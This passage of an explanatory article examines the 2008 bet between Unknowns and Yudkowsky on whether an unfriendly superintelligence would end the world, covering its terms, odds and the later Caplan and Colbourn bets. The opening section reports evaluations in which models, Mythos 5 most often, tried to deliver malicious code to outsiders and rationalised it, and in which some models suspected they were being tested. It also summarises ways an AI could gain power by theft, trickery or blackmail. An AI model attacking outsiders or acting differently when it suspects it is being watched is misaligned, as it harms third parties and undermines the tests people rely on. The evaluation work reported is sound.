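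Mythos 5 also gave bad reasons for believing the maintainer was simulated. For example, it often inferred that the maintainer was an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for AI coding assistants. A human programmer who used such assistants would have the same file. The researchers listed 15 types of clearly invalid reason, and every one they found in the models' answers favored the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. They call this "motivated reasoning" and think it probably comes from training that rewards finishing the task, but they knew too little about the training to be confident.

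Järviniemi and colleagues then ran eight models through 100 other simulated scenarios. The table shows the share of runs in which each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider and, for the other runs, the main reason found in its reasoning for not trying.

| Model | Developer | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for not doing so |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 60% | Practical obstacles |
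| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 32% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 7% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Opus 5 | Anthropic | 1% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | 0.3% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 0% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 0% | Practical obstacles |

The results count against the idea that a conversational AI will behave well without anyone trying to make it do so. Mythos 5 attacked even though it could explain in good English why the attack was wrong and its developer had trained it to behave well. This fits the standard reply's prediction that an AI can know what is right without caring about it, at least during long and difficult tasks.

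But the results don't show that Mythos 5 had inhuman goals, let alone those of a paperclip maximizer. It was trying to finish the job it had been given. People also do things they would condemn if asked, and make poor excuses for them, so its morality might be "similar" in Unknowns's sense. In that case, similarity to humans would be less reassuring than Unknowns supposed. Opus 5 attacked in only 1% of runs and usually held back because the attack was out of bounds or harmful, so the cause of Mythos 5's behavior doesn't affect all models that can converse to the same degree.

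The experiments also suggest that it is harder than Unknowns expected to show that bad behavior is unlikely. If a model makes no attack in 300 independent runs, we can be 95% confident only that its attack rate is below about 1%, and only in situations like those in the test. A model may also behave differently when it suspects a test. Anthropic's newer models attacked less than Mythos 5 but suspected much more often that someone was testing their values, and the researchers could not tell how much of the improvement was due to this suspicion. In 89% of runs, GPT-6 Astra stated in its reasoning that its tool results were fabricated, so its attacks may be poor evidence of what it would do on the real internet.

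UK AISI has since tightened the security of its tests, on the principle that the test environment must prevent harm however the model behaves. This is like putting a filter in front of the chess player. The approach doesn't require anyone to understand the model's goals, but it protects people only from the escape routes the engineers have thought of.

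## The bet: its terms, its odds and where it stands

Unknowns bet money that an unfriendly AI would not destroy the world. The bet began in the comments on Yudkowsky's December 2008 post *Disjunctions, Antipredictions, Etc*. In the post, Yudkowsky argued that some startling forecasts are really "antipredictions", which only correct for a narrow human view of what could happen. He gave the example of an Australian who told a reporter that his chances in a new lottery were fifty-fifty, because he would either win or not. Telling him "You won't win" sounds bold, but it only gives the millions of losing combinations their proper weight. Yudkowsky counted his forecast of a foom as another antiprediction.

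He also said that one way he tested his own confidence was to ask how worried he felt about having to write an excuse if the prediction failed. In response, Unknowns predicted that someone other than Yudkowsky would design a superintelligent AI, that this person would pay no attention to Friendliness, and that the world would not end. It would then "be interesting to hear Eliezer's excuses".

Yudkowsky asked whether Unknowns expected money to be worth anything to them in that situation. If so, he offered to take $10 now and pay them $1,000, plus inflation, if it happened. Unknowns posted the $10 with the means of identification and told him that his overconfidence would cost him. They also admitted that his offer had moved them very slightly toward his position, because they had not expected him to risk money on it.

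When they heard nothing, they asked whether the money had come. They did not want Yudkowsky to say "20 or 30 years from now" that it never had. He promised to inquire and later wrote, "I have received your $10 and the bet is on."

### The terms

Unknowns and Yudkowsky never wrote a contract. The *bets registry* quotes Unknowns's taunt to describe the event that would cost Yudkowsky $1,000, but the taunt does not define its terms.

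Ben Jones, the commenter who asked about timing, also asked what would count as an AI. Unknowns answered that nobody had a measure of superhuman intelligence, so the AI would only need to be clearly more intelligent than any human being. In 2010 Unknowns made this condition stricter by requiring everyone to agree that the AI was more intelligent than any person alive at the time.

Unknowns proposed a limit of one week after the AI's arrival for the world to end, since Yudkowsky seemed to think an AI could take over in that time. They did not say how much damage would count as an ending. No one settled how to prove that the designers had ignored Friendliness, although one commenter wondered how Unknowns would ever do so.

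Carl Shulman, an AI risk researcher, raised these gaps in a LessWrong discussion in August 2010. He had been explaining how an AI could gain power without advanced nanotechnology. It could steal or earn money online, rent computers, and pay, trick or blackmail people into acting for it. Unknowns objected that such methods might not destroy the world within a week, which according to Yudkowsky was the "guaranteed result" of an unfriendly superhuman AI. When Shulman asked what guarantee Unknowns meant, Unknowns replied that they meant one backed by $1,000.

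Shulman then looked up the bet and said that it "seems underspecified". Yudkowsky's offer did not mention a week. His post did, but as the time an AI might take to go from below human ability to above it, not to destroy humanity. Shulman also asked whether "attention to Friendliness" covered any concern for safety or only the design of an AI that people could trust however powerful it became, and whether the AI had to outdo people who had enhanced their own abilities. He urged the two bettors to publish clear terms.

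Unknowns replied that Yudkowsky had never contradicted the one-week limit and so had accepted it by default. They said the bet needed some limit, or nobody could win. They conceded that attention to Friendliness might be harder to judge, but thought "any attention to safety whatsoever" was too broad, because someone might keep an AI "mostly boxed" (largely cut off from the outside world) without doing anything that Yudkowsky would call Friendliness.

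The argument from silence has some force, because Yudkowsky declared the bet on after Unknowns had proposed the week in the same thread. But nothing shows that he read the proposal, and it does not match his views. He had said that his core argument would survive a foom lasting two years. In a 2016 comment on Caplan's blog that appears to be his, he said he would be "pretty shocked" if life as we know it were still going on two years after an AI could pass for human in an hour's conversation testing any ability a conversation can test.

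The one-week limit also makes the bet much easier for Unknowns to win. Suppose a company tests a superintelligent AI on an isolated computer for eight days and takes no other precaution. By Unknowns's reading, isolating the AI doesn't count as attention to Friendliness, so Yudkowsky would owe $1,000 because the world had lasted more than a week. But the AI would have had no chance to harm anyone, and Yudkowsky's prediction about what it would do if released would still be untested.

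Shulman also pointed out that, under the definitions, the AI could be only slightly superhuman and need immense amounts of hardware to think at human speed. Unknowns agreed and gave this as a reason to expect to win, since such an AI probably couldn't foom, at least within a week. They thought Yudkowsky considered this scenario extremely unlikely. They believed he expected the first AI to meet the definitions to be far more intelligent than the whole human race and able to get nanotechnology built by acting through the internet.

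The large models of the 2020s fit Unknowns's picture better in one way, since developers train them in data centers full of specialized chips. But the hardware that trains a model can then run many copies of it, so an AI only slightly better than a person could still do the work of a very large team.

### The odds

Yudkowsky received $10 and will pay $1,000 × p on average, where p is the probability of the whole event. Ignoring interest, the bet favors him if p is below 1% and Unknowns if it is above.

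Yudkowsky benefits from interest because he can invest the $10 while he waits. At 5% a year above inflation, the $10 grows to about $24 in 18 years, which raises the break-even probability to 2.4%. The table shows the break-even probability for other cases.

| Real interest rate | $1,000 due after 18 years | $1,000 due after 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 2% | 1.4% | 1.8% |
| 5% | 2.4% | 4.3% |

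These figures don't give Yudkowsky's estimate of the chance of surviving an unfriendly AI. For him to lose, three things must happen: someone builds a superintelligent AI, they pay no attention to Friendliness, and the world survives. So

p = P(AI) × P(inattention, given the AI) × P(survival, given both).

Suppose a superintelligent AI is certain to come and there is a 0.5 chance that its designers ignore Friendliness. A threshold of 1% for p then allows a 2% chance of survival if they do ignore it. If there is also only a 0.5 chance that the AI comes while both parties can still settle the bet, the allowed chance of survival rises to 4%, or almost 10% with the 2.4% threshold. Yudkowsky could therefore have made this offer while thinking that humanity had about a one-in-ten chance of surviving an AI built without care, so Unknowns was wrong to call it a guarantee.

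Another commenter in the 2008 thread, apparently Hanson, put the chance that a single AI would suddenly take over the world at less than 1%. Someone who expected no superintelligent AI at all could agree with both this number and Yudkowsky's, although the two positions look like opposites. In that case, neither number would have much to do with how an AI would behave.

The amounts were also small, and the payment might be decades away. Yudkowsky would presumably be delighted to lose, because he and the world would have survived what he feared most. His question about the value of money is also relevant, since another $1,000 would mean little to either of them if a superintelligent AI made everyone rich. Unknowns was therefore right to change their mind only slightly.

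A commenter called Cameron went further and promised, as a gesture of gratitude, to pay $1,000 if he was alive and "relatively free" several weeks after the release of an unfriendly superintelligence. Someone answered that to learn anything, he would have to sell the right to the money to the highest bidder. If the best offer was $20, for example, the buyer would think there was at least roughly a 2% chance of collecting.

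### Why the pessimist is paid first

In a bet on the end of the world, "the optimist prepays the pessimist", as Caplan put it in *Another End-of-the-World Bet* (2026), because a pessimist who turned out to be right couldn't collect or spend the winnings afterwards. The pessimist can use the money in the meantime, and repays a larger sum if the world doesn't end.

This makes the bet look like a loan. The economist Scott Sumner raised the point in 2017, when Caplan announced his own bet with Yudkowsky. Sumner asked whether he would still have to repay his mortgage if the world ended. He thought such a bet was worthwhile if it put two prominent people's predictions on record.

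How much a prepaid bet reveals depends on its implied interest rate. Yudkowsky promised a hundred times what he received. If he had been certain to pay after 18 years, he would have been borrowing at about 29% a year above inflation. He had no need to borrow $10 at that rate, so the offer makes sense only if he thought he would probably never have to pay, or didn't care much about the money.

The optimist also has to trust the pessimist to pay. One of Caplan's readers suspected that the risk of default was linked to Yudkowsky's belief in the danger, since someone who expects the world to end has less reason to save. Collateral is hard to arrange. In *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 kEUR that AI will not kill us*, a discussion of a later, similar bet, one participant was willing to bet if the other side put up an asset such as a building. Another had heard secondhand from a lawyer that a court would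 not enforce such a contract. Cash would be no better, because pessimists who receive $100 but have to lock away $200 have less to spend before the world ends, as they expect it to.

Unknowns asked for no security. They have only Yudkowsky's word, given in public.

### The bet with Caplan

Yudkowsky drafted much fuller terms for the 2017 bet. Caplan paid him $100, and Yudkowsky will pay back $200, adjusted for consumer prices, unless AI has ended the world before 1 January 2030. The AI must be "nonaligned", meaning roughly that its goals are not the ones people would want.

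| | Bet with Unknowns, 2008 | Bet with Caplan, 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky received | $10 | $100 |
| He may have to pay | $1,000 in 2008 dollars | $200 in 2017 dollars |
| Date of settlement | None | 1 January 2030 |
| AI needed for him to lose | Superintelligent, designed with no attention to Friendliness | None |
| Test of survival | None | Biological humans still live on the Earth's surface |
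| Unclear cases | No rule | A third party acceptable to both |
| Death of a bettor | No rule | Heirs can collect or may have to pay |

The survival test is the most useful fix. If an AI killed nine people in ten, Unknowns and Yudkowsky could argue about whether the world had ended, but Caplan would win without dispute. The terms also cover blame. Caplan would win in principle if a person deliberately used an obedient AI to end the world, but not if someone built an AI and "turned it loose" because they thought this was a great idea.

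The fixed date, however, means that Caplan wins if nobody has built a dangerous AI by 2030, even if Yudkowsky is right about what such an AI would do. The 2008 bet is badly drafted, but it addresses the claim that Unknowns and Yudkowsky were arguing about, because it pays only if an unfriendly superintelligence exists and people survive it.

The Caplan bet is also weaker evidence of Yudkowsky's beliefs. Ignoring interest, he can expect to gain if he thinks the world has less than a 50% chance of lasting until 2030. With real interest at 2%, $100 grows to about $129 in 13 years, which raises that threshold to about 65%. At 5.5% the money doubles, so he would break even however safe the world was. Caplan regarded the bet as mainly a wager that real interest rates would stay below that level.

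Yudkowsky was half joking, too. He explained in the comments that he had lost two bets worth thousands of dollars in 2016, one against Donald Trump winning the presidency and the other against the program AlphaGo beating the Go champion Lee Sedol. Caplan kept winning his bets, so Yudkowsky hoped to use Caplan's good luck and his own bad luck by betting on something he badly wanted not to happen. He stressed that the bet did not necessarily mean he had a strong view about the date.

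In 2026 Caplan made a second bet on the same terms, paying Greg Colbourn $250 in return for $500 plus inflation in 2030. This bet is stronger evidence of what the pessimist believes, because doubling the money in less than four years means a real interest rate of at least 19%. Caplan added that he had never met anyone with such fears who claimed to be borrowing heavily to enjoy their last years. Some of them may have a better use for money. A participant in the earlier Colbourn discussion argued that Colbourn should give his money to PauseAI, which campaigns to halt the development of advanced AI, rather than tie it up in a bet.

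### Where the bet stands

The *bets registry* lists the 2008 bet under "Bets decided eventually" and, as of its last edit in May 2022, gave no outcome for it. Other entries do have outcomes, including one in which Yudkowsky lost $25 by betting that a standard physics reference for 2014 would not contain conclusive evidence of the Higgs boson.

The bet has no date on which Yudkowsky can win. He keeps the $10 if nobody ever builds a superintelligent AI, if every such AI is Friendly, or if the world ends. Jones had joked that Yudkowsky might improve his odds by donating the $10 to his institute. This would work, very slightly, if the donation made the first superintelligent AI more likely to be Friendly.

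By December 2026 AI had not clearly met the first condition. The strongest models solve mathematical problems that had defeated experts and do programming work that would take a skilled person days, but they still fail at some things that most people find easy. Superiority in one field was never enough. When Unknowns and Shulman were discussing the bet in 2010, the chess program Rybka was already rated about 3265, compared with a peak of 2851 for the former world champion Garry Kasparov. Unknowns's rule also requires everyone to agree, and people plainly don't agree that any current model is more intelligent than every human being.

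If a later model does qualify, the argument will be about whether its designers ignored Friendliness. Companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI train their models to behave well and test whether they do. Taken literally, the bet covers only designers who pay no attention "at all" to Friendliness, so it would exclude these companies and Yudkowsky would owe nothing. But Yudkowsky's Friendly AI would come with a guarantee about its goals, which no developer can offer. On Unknowns's 2010 reading, ordinary safety work doesn't count as attention to Friendliness, so Unknowns could still win the bet with an AI from one of these companies.

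Yudkowsky's recent views make the literal reading awkward for him. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), he and Nate Soares argued that a superintelligent AI made with anything like present methods would kill everyone. If one arrived and people survived, he could hardly credit the developers' precautions. He could still consistently say that the developers had paid attention to the problem but done the work badly.

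In January 2017, someone writing as the person who had paid Yudkowsky $10 gave a third version of the condition in a comment on Caplan's announcement. Under this version, Yudkowsky would owe $1,000 if someone created a "nonaligned" superintelligent AI and the world was not destroyed. These terms are better for Unknowns, since an AI can turn out nonaligned however hard its designers tried to align it. The commenter was "quite certain" that any future AI would be nonaligned and that the world would survive, and thought the main uncertainty was whether anyone would build a superintelligence at all.

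Inflation had raised the prize from $1,000 to about $1,545 by September 2025, based on the US Bureau of Labor Statistics' consumer price index, which was 210.2 in December 2008 and 324.8 in September 2025. With the price rises since then, Yudkowsky would owe roughly $1,600 at the end of 2026. To collect it, Unknowns would have to come forward with identification matching what they put in the envelope, and Yudkowsky would need to have kept his half.
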